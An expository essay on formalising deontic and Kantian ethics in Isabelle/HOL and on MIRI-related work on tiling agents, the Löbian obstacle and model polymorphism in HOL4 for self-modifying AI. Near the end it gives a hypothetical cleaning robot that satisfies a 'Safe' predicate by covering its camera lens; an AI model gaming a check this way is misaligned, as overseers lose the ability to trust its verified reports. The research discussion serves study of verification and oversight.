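Standard deontic logic adds one symbol to ordinary logic. Op means that p ought to be the case. An act is forbidden if its absence is obligatory (O¬p), and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O¬p). Logicians usually explain O with possible worlds: Op is true if p holds in every ideal world, where everybody does what they should. The two main axioms are:

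K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

Under axiom K, if p is obligatory (Op) and it is obligatory that p implies q, then q is also obligatory. Axiom D rules out contradictory obligations, and it holds as long as there is at least one ideal world. The logic has no axiom that derives p from Op, because people sometimes break rules.

### A broken promise

Standard deontic logic fails on *contrary-to-duty* obligations, which tell people what to do once they have done something wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses the example of a promise. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday in any case. Let k mean that you keep the promise and a that you apologise on Saturday. Four sentences then seem true:

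1. You ought to keep your promise: Ok
2. It ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise: O(k → ¬a)
3. If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise: ¬k → Oa
4. You don't keep it: ¬k

Sentence 2 gives Ok → O¬a by axiom K, and with sentence 1 this gives O¬a. Sentences 3 and 4 give Oa. So you both ought to apologise and ought not to, which contradicts axiom D, even though the story is consistent.

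Dropping D doesn't help much, because the logic still derives both obligations and, from them, that everything is obligatory. Rewriting the sentences creates a different problem. If sentence 2 becomes k → O¬a, it follows from sentence 4, since a conditional with a false "if" part is true. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬k → a), it follows from sentence 1. But in English, none of the four sentences follows from the others.

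A better solution is to make conditional obligation basic. O(q | p) means that q ought to be the case given p. In a logic called system E, developed by the philosopher Lennart Åqvist, worlds rank from better to worse, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The promise then needs only four worlds:

| Rank | Promise | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Kept | No |
| Second | Kept | Yes |
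| Third | Broken | Yes |
| Worst | Broken | No |

You ought to keep the promise because you keep it in the best world overall. If you keep it, you ought not to apologize, because the best world with a kept promise has no apology. If you break it, you ought to apologize, because the best world with a broken promise has an apology. All three obligations are true together, and they stay true even if the actual world is one of the two lowest-ranked worlds.

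In system E, an unconditional obligation concerns the best world overall, so the system implies that you ought not to apologise even after you break the promise. It gives the useful answer only if you ask what you ought to do *given that you broke the promise*. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a different logic with separate symbols for ideal and actual obligations. Ideally, you ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but once you have settled on breaking it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action.

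### A deontic logic inside higher-order logic

Isabelle/HOL has no symbol for obligation. Instead of writing a new prover for each deontic logic, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, define the logic's symbols in terms Isabelle already has. A deontic formula becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. With some names changed, the definition of obligation in system E is:

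```isabelle
best φ   ≡ λv. φ v ∧ (∀x. φ x ⟶ v R x)
O(ψ | φ) ≡ λw. ∀v. best φ v ⟶ ψ v
```

`v R x` means that world v is at least as good as world x. The first line picks out the φ-worlds that are at least as good as every other φ-world, and the second requires ψ to hold in all of them. The complete definition of system E takes about 30 lines. Isabelle's automatic provers and its model finder, Nitpick, can then work on deontic formulas without being modified. Because the definitions become part of the trusted base, the group also proves on paper that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

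Their main test comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. A company must process personal data lawfully and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. A contract also requires it to keep data it processes lawfully. In the test, the company has unlawfully processed the data of a customer called Peter.

In standard deontic logic, Nitpick found no model of these rules, and a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Isabelle also proved that somebody ought to kill Mary, another person in the example. In system E, Nitpick found a model of the rules and a counterexample to the claim about Mary.

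Benzmüller and colleagues don't report testing whether the system E version implies that the company should erase Peter's data. As with the apology, the answer depends on the conditions included in the query. Without any conditions, their rules imply an obligation to keep the data, because the company processed them lawfully in the best worlds overall. The rules imply an obligation to erase the data only if the user adds the condition that the company processed them unlawfully. A machine that relied on this theory would have to include every relevant violation in its query.

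### Gewirth's argument for rights

Gewirth, an American philosopher, argued that anyone who acts at all must accept, on pain of self-contradiction, that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. In outline, the argument is:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose whatsoever.
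4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a claim right to them, so others ought not to interfere.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent.

András Kornai proposed in 2014 that this principle could keep an artificial general intelligence in check. A machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself.

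In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller reconstructed Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL. They extended Carmo and Jones's logic with David Kaplan's theory of the word "I", in which a sentence's truth can depend on who says it. They defined a claim right to something to mean that nobody ought to interfere with it. They first proved that each agent must claim the right for itself. In April 2019 they added a stronger version, in which each agent must also grant it to all the others.

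Isabelle would not accept the argument as Gewirth wrote it. Their file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, adds several assumptions to close the gaps:

- Being an agent is an essential property of whoever has it. One consequence is that agents recognise each other as agents.
- If something is possible, it ought to be the case given that it is necessarily good for me. This is meant to express the idea of seeking the good.
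- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. Kant's better-known principle is that "ought" implies "can".
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not actually possible.

The axiom about interference applies in both directions, so if an earthquake makes somebody's well-being impossible, the axiom implies that some individual has interfered with that well-being.

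Fuenmayor and Benzmüller ran Nitpick several times as they added axioms. At first it found a model with a single world. Once they added axioms that everyone could have freedom and well-being and could also lack them, the model needed two worlds. The final model has two worlds, one individual and one speaker's point of view, which shows that the axioms are consistent. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), they report that a standard laptop can check the whole proof in under a second.

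### An unused premise

In the published proof, the assumption that I act for a purpose yields steps 1 and 2, and nothing after step 2 depends on it. The proof therefore gives a right to freedom and well-being to every individual in the theory, whether or not that individual ever acts. The cause is the axiom about seeking the good. Written with ◇ for "possible", it is:

◇φ → O(φ | φ is necessarily good for a)

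"Necessarily good" here means good from every speaker's point of view, so a claim that something is necessarily good is either true in all worlds or false in all of them. In Carmo and Jones's logic, O(φ | σ) can be true only if φ and σ hold together in at least one world. The axiom asserts this obligation for every possible φ, where σ is the condition that φ is necessarily good. It therefore implies that everything possible is necessarily good for everybody.

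Now let φ be "I lack freedom and well-being". By one of the axioms, φ is possible, so it is necessarily good for me, and the remaining steps of the proof show that it ought to be the case. The same steps give each individual a claim right to any property it could have or lack, including the property of having an unfree neighbour. Nitpick can still find a model because Carmo and Jones's logic allows two obligations that cannot both be met.

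Replacing the axiom with an ordinary implication fixes the problem. Under the new axiom, if φ is necessarily good for a and could be either true or false, then φ ought to be the case. The original axiom implies this one, so Nitpick's model still satisfies it. The argument for rights still works, but it now needs the premise that I act, together with the axiom that agency is essential. One could have found the problem by searching for unwanted theorems, but not by searching for a model.

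### The layers of LogiKEy

LogiKEy, the general method of Benzmüller and colleagues, divides the work into three layers. The bottom layer, L1, contains logics such as system E. Developers define a logic in Isabelle, check that it is consistent, prove that the translation is faithful, and test the logic on standard puzzles. L2 contains moral and legal theories written in those logics, such as the GDPR rules or Gewirth's principle. L3 contains applications. Work on a higher layer can force changes to a lower one, as when the GDPR example showed that standard deontic logic was unsuitable.

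The intended application is an "ethical governor" for an AI system. The system's planner proposes an action, and a separate reasoner judges whether it is acceptable before the system carries it out, using the L2 theory and relevant facts about the situation. The reasoner also explains its judgment and can base the explanation on the rules it used. One example is a smart home that handles personal data all day and checks its actions against the GDPR.

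The planner can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the governor checks only the proposed action. This makes the design attractive, but the governor needs a true description of the action and a correct theory. Benzmüller and colleagues left practical use in cars, homes and robots to future research, but they give better evidence that automated checks can find mistakes in philosophical arguments. For example, the prover LEO-II found an inconsistency that people had overlooked in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

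### Kant's universal-law test

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) formalises Kant's rule that people should act only on personal principles, or *maxims*, that they could will everyone to follow. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading, in which a maxim fails if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted it. For example, if everyone who needed money falsely promised to repay loans, lenders would stop lending, and the false promises would no longer bring in money.

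Singh represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal, such as "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". The other definitions, in words, are:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| A person wills the maxim | Whenever C holds, the person does A |
| The maxim is effective for a person | G comes about exactly when the person wills the maxim |
| The maxim is not universalisable | If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective |

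The universal law is an axiom that prohibits any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable. The formalisation adds about 100 lines to an existing Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's logic. Nitpick confirmed that the axiom doesn't already follow from that logic. It also found a model with one world and two people that satisfies both the logic and the axiom, so they are consistent.

Singh also wrote eight tests based on the philosophical literature. They check, for instance, that obligations apply to everyone equally, that they never conflict, and that the system can prohibit both "conventional" acts such as promising falsely and "natural" acts such as murder. Natural acts are harder to prohibit under some readings of Kant, because murder remains possible even if everyone commits it. The logic without Kant's law passed none of the tests, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two,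 and Singh's passed all eight.

Singh then applied the system to two problems from Korsgaard. A liar's goal requires somebody to believe a falsehood, but a joker's goal doesn't, so lying should be wrong and joking permissible. Isabelle accepted proofs of both. It also accepted a proof that you may lie to a murderer who is looking for a victim in your house and hides his intentions from you.

### Why every well-formed maxim fails the test

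Singh found that the universal law leads to a contradiction if it applies to maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The requirement of well-formedness is meant to exclude these, by ruling out circumstances that already contain the act or the goal. For a person s, it is:

∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))) w

In any world, "not (C → G)" is true only if C is true and G is false. The definition therefore requires that, in every world, the circumstances hold, the goal is unmet, and the person doesn't perform the act. A person who never performs the act in those circumstances doesn't will the maxim, so "everyone wills the maxim" is false in every world. The statement "if everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective" is then automatically true, and the axiom prohibits the maxim regardless of its content.

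The published proof about lying shows this. It uses the form of the maxim, its well-formedness, the fact that the circumstances hold and the universal law, but not the definition of a lie or the assumption that people stop believing a statement if everyone lies about it. The same steps would prove that a well-formed joke is prohibited. If "permissible" has its usual meaning of "not prohibited", the assumptions of the theorem about joking must contradict each other, so the theorem applies to no joke. As Singh acknowledges in a code comment, the proof about the murderer also doesn't use the assumptions about belief that Korsgaard's argument depends on.

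To express what Singh intended, the definition should require only that C → G and C → A(s) each fail in *some* world. The consistency check and the eight tests would then need to be rerun. More tests would also be needed, since none of the eight checks whether the system permits a harmless act.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) proposes a newer logic for the same test, with proofs on paper. The logic represents causes explicitly. A maxim fails if an agent who wills both the maxim and its universal version must will that the act both causes and doesn't cause the goal. Olson uses it to prove that false promising, murdering a rival for a job and never helping anyone are wrong. The logic also separates strict duties, such as not murdering, from looser ones, such as helping someone at some point.

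Each proof needs background facts. In the false-promising case, one is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever makes a false one. This assumption is so strong that a single false promise destroys trust, and the contradiction arises even if nobody else follows the maxim. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add words such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

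### Choosing a theory and a logic

All these projects face the objection that people disagree about ethics. Beyleveld (2012), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, acknowledges that Gewirth's central claim has met with widespread scepticism. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller reply that they aim to show that a computer can represent and check a complex moral theory, not to defend Gewirth's. Singh chose Kant's ethics because it is easier to formalise than its rivals. A consequentialist system would need to predict and add up the effects of an act, and a system based on virtues would need a formal account of character. Both positions are reasonable for research on methods, but neither helps someone who has to choose a theory for a real machine.

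Deontic logicians haven't agreed on a single logic. Benzmüller and colleagues expect this to continue and see it as a reason to use higher-order logic as a common framework for comparing many deontic logics. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it. They answer that many practical questions fall into simpler parts of the logic that Isabelle's provers handle well. In one exception, a student project on a logic of action and time, the model finders returned nothing useful because that logic needs infinite models and the tools search only finite ones.

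### Describing a real act

Somebody also has to translate each situation into the terms of the theory. Singh's system takes a maxim, which consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, plus facts such as what counts as a lie. The choice of circumstances can decide the verdict. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" might pass the universal-law test, since few people have that name. Singh replies that a name is not morally relevant, but concedes that the system has no definition of moral relevance. Singh also gives the example of a military drone that could bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Someone must decide whether to include the hospital in the maxim before the system can evaluate the attack.

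Olson faces the same difficulty in describing acts. If a murder is described by the true statement that Karli "destroys a collection of cells", the logic may permit it. Olson concludes that the method reduces the need for human moral judgement but may not remove it. Legal texts often leave terms vague on purpose, so Benzmüller and colleagues suggest that experts try precise readings and use Isabelle to see what follows from each.

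Some recent work uses language models for the translation into formal logic. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses them to translate legal texts into a logic in which rules can have exceptions. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), which cites LogiKEy, makes the logic adjustable when language models reason with formal tools.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) uses translation to test the language models' own moral views. It keeps a scenario fixed and varies the wording of the question. One prompt about a lie stresses the universal rule of truthfulness, for example, while another stresses the duty to protect a vulnerable person. It then translates the answers into modal logic, which includes deontic logic, and checks them for conflicts. A conflict could mean that the model contradicted itself, but it could also come from a translation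 error or from the choice of logic. If a model answered with the four sentences about the broken promise, its answers would be contradictory in standard deontic logic but not in system E.

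## An agent that must prove its successor safe in HOL4

Proofs about utility functions, plans and duties usually assume a program that stays the same while it runs. An AI that can rewrite its own code might lose its goal in the process. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, turned this worry into a problem in logic. Their agent may replace itself only if it proves that the new version will keep the same goal, and every later version follows the same rule. They called these *tiling* agents because each one approves another much like itself, the way one tile follows another across a floor.

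If such an agent is built in the obvious way and uses ordinary mathematical logic, it can't approve even an exact copy of itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, spent several years looking for a way round this. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, a Cambridge computer scientist, then implemented one candidate solution in the proof assistant HOL4.

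### An untrusted suggester and a simple verifier

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent that acts on proofs. It has a *fallback policy*, a default action for every observation, which could be to do nothing. It also has a *suggester*, a clever program that nobody fully trusts. Given an observation o, the suggester proposes an action a together with a proof that

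EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

where EU is expected utility. A small *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and if it is invalid or missing, the agent takes the fallback action.

The agent checks the suggester's output as a kernel checks a tactic's, so the suggester can be buggy or even malicious and the agent will still do at least as well as its fallback. If the fallback is to do nothing, it is unlikely to do much good, but also unlikely to destroy the world. The guarantee depends on the definition of EU, which contains nearly everything the agent assumes about its environment. The agent never has to calculate EU, because its proofs only need to refer to the definition.

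Rewriting itself is one more action for this agent, because an action covers both what the robot's arm does and what program the robot runs next. To justify a rewrite, the suggester can prove three facts:

1. The action installs the new program.
2. The new program's fallback policy does at least as well as the old fallback.
3. The new program always does at least as well as its own fallback.

Together these imply that the rewrite is at least as good as the old fallback. (The full version also includes the chance that outside interference stops the agent from following its program.) The first two facts are about the world and may be easy to prove for a modest rewrite.

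The third fact is harder to prove than it looks. If the new program has the same design, the old agent can see from its code that it will either take its fallback action or take an action that comes with a valid proof of being at least as good. But this only shows that a proof will *exist*. To conclude that the action is at least as good, the old agent also needs the principle that any statement the new agent's proof system proves is true. Logicians call this a *reflection principle*. People use it without noticing when they convince themselves that the suggester-verifier design is safe.

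The agent can't avoid the principle by checking its successor's proofs in advance. A successor worth building will find actions that the agent would not have thought of, so the agent has to reason from the successor's design without knowing what the successor will do. The same difficulty affects the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's similar design for a program that rewrites itself when it proves that the rewrite is an improvement.

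### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

Let T be the agent's proof system, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Ideally, T would prove □φ → φ for every statement φ about the successor's actions. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can prove □φ → φ only when it can prove φ.

His theorem applies to any T that includes a modest amount of arithmetic. Such a system can describe its own proofs, by coding them as numbers, and it has three properties:

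- (a) If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ.
- (b) T proves that □(φ → ψ) implies □φ → □ψ, since joining a proof of "if φ then ψ" to a proof of φ makes a proof of ψ.
- (c) T proves that □φ implies □□φ, which is property (a) stated inside T.

The coding also makes it possible to construct a sentence L that refers to itself, and that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". The argument then runs as follows, with every line a theorem of T:

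| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | How L was constructed |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Line 1, with (a) and (b) |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Line 2, with (b) |
| 4 | □L → □φ | Line 3, with (c) |
| 5 | □φ → φ | The reflection principle |
| 6 | □L → φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | L | Line 6, which is equivalent to L |
| 8 | □L | Line 7, with (a) |
| 9 | φ | Lines 6 and 8 |

The table applies to any φ. Suppose φ is "wiping the disk is at least as good as doing nothing". If T contains the reflection principle for φ, then T proves φ, and the verifier will let the agent wipe the disk. If T contains the principle for every action, then T proves that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback.

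Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T doesn't prove 0 = 1", meaning that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The agent will therefore approve anything if it has the reflection principle for its own proof system, and can't approve a copy of itself if it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the second difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

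Some systems can avoid the obstacle by giving up some freedom to change themselves. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), consider an operating system that can install updates but must never overwrite a certain file. Its designers could forbid updates that change the update mechanism, including the proof checker, and require a proof that the rest of each update is safe until the next update replaces it. They would then have to establish only once, from outside the system, that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the statements they prove are true. The obstacle returns if updates may also change the update mechanism. An agent that redesigns itself completely would need that freedom, but many useful systems would not.

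### A button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use a small example to show how the reflection principle goes wrong in practice. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step.

Suppose the agent's proof system includes the reflection principle. The agent can then argue that if it waits now, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. Since the reflection principle lets it assume that whatever is proved is true, it concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases and that waiting does no harm. It repeats this argument at every step, so it keeps waiting and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

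Now suppose the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without a reflection principle. It can't complete the argument, because it can't infer "the button will be pressed" from "my next version will have a proof". It therefore takes its fallback action and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox here, so any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

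Real AI systems don't decide by formal proof, so the obstacle may not affect them. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents keep their goals. Demski and colleagues sketch results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of *updateless* decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Agents that avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem may still face the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system by Paul Christiano and others, which replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid the obstacle, let an agent put off pressing the button by almost the same argument.

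### Descending trust

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving that whatever it proves is true, but it doesn't prevent the system from proving this about a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. With this approach, called *descending trust*, an agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅.

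The proof assistant Nuprl has an old version of the idea. In 1990, Stuart Allen and others gave Nuprl a reflection rule. Each use of the rule has a numbered level and may rely only on proofs from lower levels. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman had studied towers of theories like this much earlier.

A self-modifying agent that starts at T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times. Kumar and Fallenstein later gave an example that starts at T₁₀₀, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its parent. For example, T₁ can prove that ZFC is consistent, but T₀ can't.

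Fallenstein and Soares describe another sequence of theories in which each accepts the proofs of the next, higher-numbered one, so the agent never runs out of theories. The theories accept these proofs only for statements that some property holds at every time, where a computer can check the property at any given time. Invariants such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" qualify if a computer can simulate the environment. A comparison of total rewards also qualifies if later rewards count for less and a computer can calculate them. The goal that caused the procrastination paradox, "somebody presses the button sooner or later", doesn't qualify, because no finite wait would refute it.

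*Model polymorphism* keeps the falling numbers of descending trust but leaves the starting number open. The agent proves that for *every* number t, its successor is safe for t rewrites if t levels of trust are available, rather than proving safety only for a fixed number such as seven. The idea comes from Fallenstein and Soares's technical report *Vingean Reflection*, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces as work on how an agent can reason about later versions of itself. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that authors can't predict what a character smarter than themselves would do.

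### HOL inside HOL4

All this was still theory. MIRI's *New paper* explains that researchers had done little practical work on describing a proof assistant inside itself, and that theory alone might mislead them about where the engineering would be hard. Fallenstein and Kumar chose higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of HOL4.

There are two copies of the logic to keep apart. *Outer HOL* is the logic in which users of HOL4 prove theorems. *Inner HOL* is a description of the same logic, written in outer HOL as data. In outer HOL, `Suc x` is a number, the successor of x. The inner copy is a piece of syntax:

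```text
Comb (Const "Suc" (Fun Num Num)) (Var "x" Num)
```

which means "the constant called Suc applied to the variable called x". Corner marks are a shorthand for this, so ⌜Suc x⌝ is the inner copy of `Suc x`. Outer HOL also has a definition of what counts as a proof in inner HOL, so a theorem of outer HOL can mention that ⌜φ⌝ has a proof.

The first ingredient was a proof that inner HOL is sound, which Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already completed in HOL4 in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. Soundness means that if inner HOL proves a statement, the statement is true in every model of inner HOL. A model is an interpretation that assigns a set to each type, and assigns each term a member of its type's set. Soundness alone doesn't give a reflection principle, because some model might interpret "Suc" as a function other than the successor function. In that model, a statement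 about "Suc" would be true of the other function instead.

Fallenstein and Kumar constructed a *reflective* model, in which inner terms have the same meanings as their outer originals. Their function `to_inner` sends each outer value to its own set in the model. They then wrote a program that takes any suitable statement and proves that the meaning of its inner copy matches the original. The program works from the smallest parts upward, so for `Suc x` it first proves a match for `Suc` and another for `x`, then combines them using the rule for applying a function.

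A reflection principle follows. If inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then by soundness ⌜φ⌝ is true in the reflective model. Since ⌜φ⌝ means the same there as φ does outside, φ is true.

MIRI notes that the worst unexpected difficulty came from polymorphism, which lets one definition serve for many types. A function for reversing lists, for example, works on lists of numbers, lists of lists of numbers and so on without end, and the model has to interpret each case correctly. Fallenstein and Kumar's program handles only the finitely many cases that a given statement uses. It also labels each set with its type, so that values of different types are never the same set. The program is about 1,800 lines of code, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

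### The price of a model

By Gödel's theorem, none of this can come free. If HOL could prove that inner HOL has a model, it would have proved its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that some type, called μ, is large enough for its members to serve as the sets of the model. The exact assumption is that μ is *strongly inaccessible*, which means that

- μ is uncountable;
- if a set is smaller than μ, the collection of all its subsets is also smaller than μ; and
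- joining together fewer than μ sets, each smaller than μ, always gives a set smaller than μ.

The natural numbers have the last two properties, with "smaller" meaning "finite". A finite set has finitely many subsets, and finitely many finite sets join into a finite set. Similarly, a set smaller than a strongly inaccessible μ has fewer than μ subsets, and fewer than μ such sets join into a set smaller than μ, but here the smaller sets can be infinite. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that such a μ exists. Fallenstein and Kumar chose to assume that one exists because set theorists have studied this assumption for a long time. The earlier soundness work had assumed a list of set-theoretic axioms directly, and Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that this list follows from the better-known assumption.

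Their first result, for a statement about a predicate called `Safe`, then has this form:

```text
strongly_inaccessible μ ∧ ind ≺ μ  ⟹
  (inner HOL proves ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝)  ⟹  ∀t. Safe t 0
```

Here `ind` is HOL's basic infinite type, and ≺ means "is smaller than". HOL4 can prove a theorem like this for any statement that doesn't mention μ, even a false one. If the statement is false, the theorem implies that it has no proof in inner HOL.

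The theorem works for only one succession, because outer HOL assumes an inaccessible μ while the inner proof may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL. To approve its own successor by the same argument, the successor would need an inaccessible type of its own. If the inner proof also assumed one, the outer theorem would need two, one larger than the other. By Gödel's theorem, the outer assumption must always be stronger.

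### LCA and the theorem about `Safe`

Fallenstein and Kumar turn this regress into a definition. `LCA`, presumably short for "large-cardinal assumption", takes a number and a set:

```text
LCA 0 P        ⟺  ind ≼ P
LCA (n + 1) P  ⟺  strongly_inaccessible P ∧
                   ∃Q. Q ⊆ P ∧ Q ≺ P ∧ LCA n Q
```

`LCA 0 P` only requires P to be at least as large as `ind`. `LCA 1 P` requires P to be strongly inaccessible and to contain a smaller set at least as large as `ind`. `LCA 2 P` requires P to be strongly inaccessible and to contain a smaller strongly inaccessible set. In general, `LCA n P` means that P is the largest in a nest of n strongly inaccessible sets.

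The predicate `Safe t v` concerns a system v, represented by a number. It means that v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. `Safe 0 v` concerns v alone, up to the moment it is replaced. Before the system installs an update v, it requires a proof in inner HOL of

∀t. LCA t μ ⟹ Safe t v

The main theorem states what such a proof is worth:

```text
∀v. (inner HOL proves ⌜∀t. LCA t μ ⟹ Safe t v⌝)  ⟹
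    ∀t. LCA (t + 1) μ  ⟹  Safe t v
```

The conclusion is the statement that inner HOL proved, except that `LCA t` has become `LCA (t + 1)`. The extra level is needed to construct the model. If μ satisfies `LCA (t + 1)`, it is inaccessible and has a nest of t levels inside it, so it can supply a model of inner HOL in which ⌜LCA t μ⌝ is true. Inner HOL has proved that `LCA t μ` implies `Safe t v`, so ⌜Safe t v⌝ is also true in that model. Because the model is reflective, `Safe t v` is then true outside it. Each value of t may need a slightly different model, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

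### Two replacements, step by step

Suppose a system v₀ will replace itself with v₁, which will replace itself with v₂. The designers want `Safe 2 v₀` and assume `LCA 2 μ`.

The designers check by ordinary means that v₀ behaves safely until its first replacement. They must then show `Safe 1 v₁` for any v₁ that v₀ might install. The count is now 1 instead of 2 because one of the two updates has already happened. Since v₀ installs nothing without the required proof, there must be a proof in inner HOL of ⌜∀t. LCA t μ ⟹ Safe t v₁⌝. The theorem, with t = 1, gives `Safe 1 v₁` if `LCA 2 μ` holds, which the designers have assumed.

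The proof about v₁ must also cover v₂, and it could do so in the same way. For t = 1, the goal is to prove `Safe 1 v₁` assuming `LCA 1 μ`. The proof shows that v₁ behaves safely until it is replaced, which leaves `Safe 0 v₂`. The theorem, now used inside inner HOL with t = 0, gives `Safe 0 v₂` if `LCA 1 μ` holds, which the proof already assumes.

| System | To show | May assume | Needed from its successor | Level the theorem requires |
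|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | `Safe 2 v₀` | `LCA 2 μ` | `Safe 1 v₁` | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| v₁ | `Safe 1 v₁` | `LCA 1 μ` | `Safe 0 v₂` | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| v₂ | `Safe 0 v₂` | `LCA 0 μ` | Nothing | None |

In the first two rows, the theorem requires the same level that the proof may assume. Using the theorem raises the number in `LCA` by one, and moving to the successor lowers the number in `Safe` by one, so the two changes cancel. The numbers in the table go down, as in descending trust, but no version of the system has a number built into it. Every version must meet the same requirement, in the same logic, for every t at once, so a proof about the hundredth version would look the same as the proof about v₁.

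To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the designers have to assume `LCA t μ` for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this assumption holds in a suitable model if there is a *Mahlo cardinal*, an inaccessible cardinal so large that it has as many inaccessible cardinals below it as it has members. That is a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal, though set theorists do use it. Because it concerns pure mathematics and not, for example, whether the system's sensors work, it is probably one of the safer assumptions that a designer of such a system would have to make without proof.

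The definition of `Safe` is the larger worry, because model polymorphism preserves a goal specification without improving it. The theorem holds for any predicate with two numerical arguments, and one of Fallenstein and Kumar's examples is "v is not t + 1". A designer might define `Safe` for a cleaning robot to mean that the camera reports no dirt. The robot could then rewrite itself any number of times with a valid proof at every step, and each version could still satisfy `Safe` by covering the lens.

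### Botworld

The 2015 theorem is about a replacement mechanism in general, and the next step was to build an agent that used it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, recommended a grant of $36,750 to Kumar for *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, a project to implement toy agents that would reason about their own modifications. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) included reviews of the HOL4 paper. In its reply, MIRI admitted that this work had been slow because HOL was unpolished in places. MIRI also hoped the work would encourage developers of theorem provers to support this kind of reasoning.

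Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) reported on their progress in slides for a conference at Asilomar, California. They used *Botworld*, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy each other, so a robot's own program is part of the world it acts on. They aimed to create a suggester-verifier robot that could change itself into another robot of the same design and prove the change safe. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a particular robot is never destroyed.

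By then Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the design was correct. They were still working on a library for model polymorphism. They also relied on several large projects that Kumar had worked on with other researchers, including CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and Candle, a still-unfinished theorem prover that was to be verified down to the program that runs it.

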